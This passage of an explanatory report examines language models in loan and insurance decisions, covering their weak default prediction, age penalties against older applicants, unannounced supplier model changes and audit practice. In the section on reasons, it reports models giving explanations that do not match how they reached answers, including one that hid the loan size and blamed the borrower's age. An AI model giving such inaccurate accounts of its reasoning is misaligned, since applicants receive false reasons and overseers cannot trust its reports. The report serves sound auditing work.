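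With those original instructions, the model's rates predicted missed payments, but not significantly once the researchers accounted for the credit score. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 21 facts about each of 79,200 loans. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for a boosted-tree model trained on similar loans. Combining the best language model with the boosted model gave 0.70, worse than the boosted model alone. Newer models may do better, but a lender would have to show this with its own loans before claiming a business need.

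Because a language model is not built from a loan history, it would also have difficulty meeting Regulation B's definition of a statistically sound scoring system, which matters if the model considers age. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds with the same finances and proposed interest rates 0.17 percentage points higher. Regulation B does not allow even a statistically sound system to impose such a penalty.

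### Updates by the supplier

In July 2024, Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment from April. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.44. A second July run, with a setting that allows more randomness, produced an approval gap of 12.9 points, so random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain the change since the first experiment. The researchers suggest that the supplier may have changed the underlying model.

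Upstart also replaced its model before the monitor had finished, but it knew what it had changed, while a lender that rents a language model may not know what the provider has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* recommends a separate audit for each configuration in use. For a lender, that would mean testing the exact model version, instructions and application format together, and repeating the test when any of them changes.

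### Reasons that may not explain the answer

The explanation a language model gives for refusing a loan is itself generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Lenders may still be tempted to use these explanations in adverse action notices because the model can write them easily.

AlMarri and colleagues asked each model whether a variable would help or hurt an application, then used Shapley values to estimate the variable's actual influence on the model's predictions. Gemma 2's answer was that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts, but in its predictions, high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. The question was about the variable in general, so the mismatch is only indirect evidence about explanations of individual decisions. Checking those explanations is slow because, with 21 variables, the Shapley method needed about 440 requests to the model for each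 applicant.

A language model can cause problems even when it only explains a decision made by a conventional model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a borrower who wanted a loan equal to a year's income and had a predicted default risk of 94 percent. The size of the loan contributed about three times as much to that prediction as any other factor. The language model's explanation omitted it and attributed the risk to the borrower's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had slightly lowered the prediction. One case cannot establish an error rate, but a lender that copied this explanation into a notice would have given false reasons, including age, a protected trait.

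### What lenders and insurers use

The experiments do not show that lenders let language models decide on loans. Bowen and colleagues cite surveys in which 75 to 80 percent of firms used some form of AI, and report that JPMorgan had given language-model tools to thousands of employees, but those figures cover many tasks other than underwriting. They did not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models to underwrite mortgages, and National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions on new mortgages. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* acknowledges that using a language model directly for lending decisions is not standard practice. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote in May 2026 that language models were not standard as stand-alone credit-risk models. There is less evidence about insurers, and the pricing study was an experiment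 on past policies.

Tripathy and Buckmann think it more plausible that a language model would extract information from documents for a conventional score. For example, the model might read an employer's letter and rate the applicant's job security from 1 to 10, and a scorecard might then award points for the rating. Anyone could see the points, but not how the model chose the rating. An auditor could change the name in the letter to see whether the rating changes, then compare average ratings between groups of real applicants.

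US banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative models, including language models, so it does not cover how banks should validate them.
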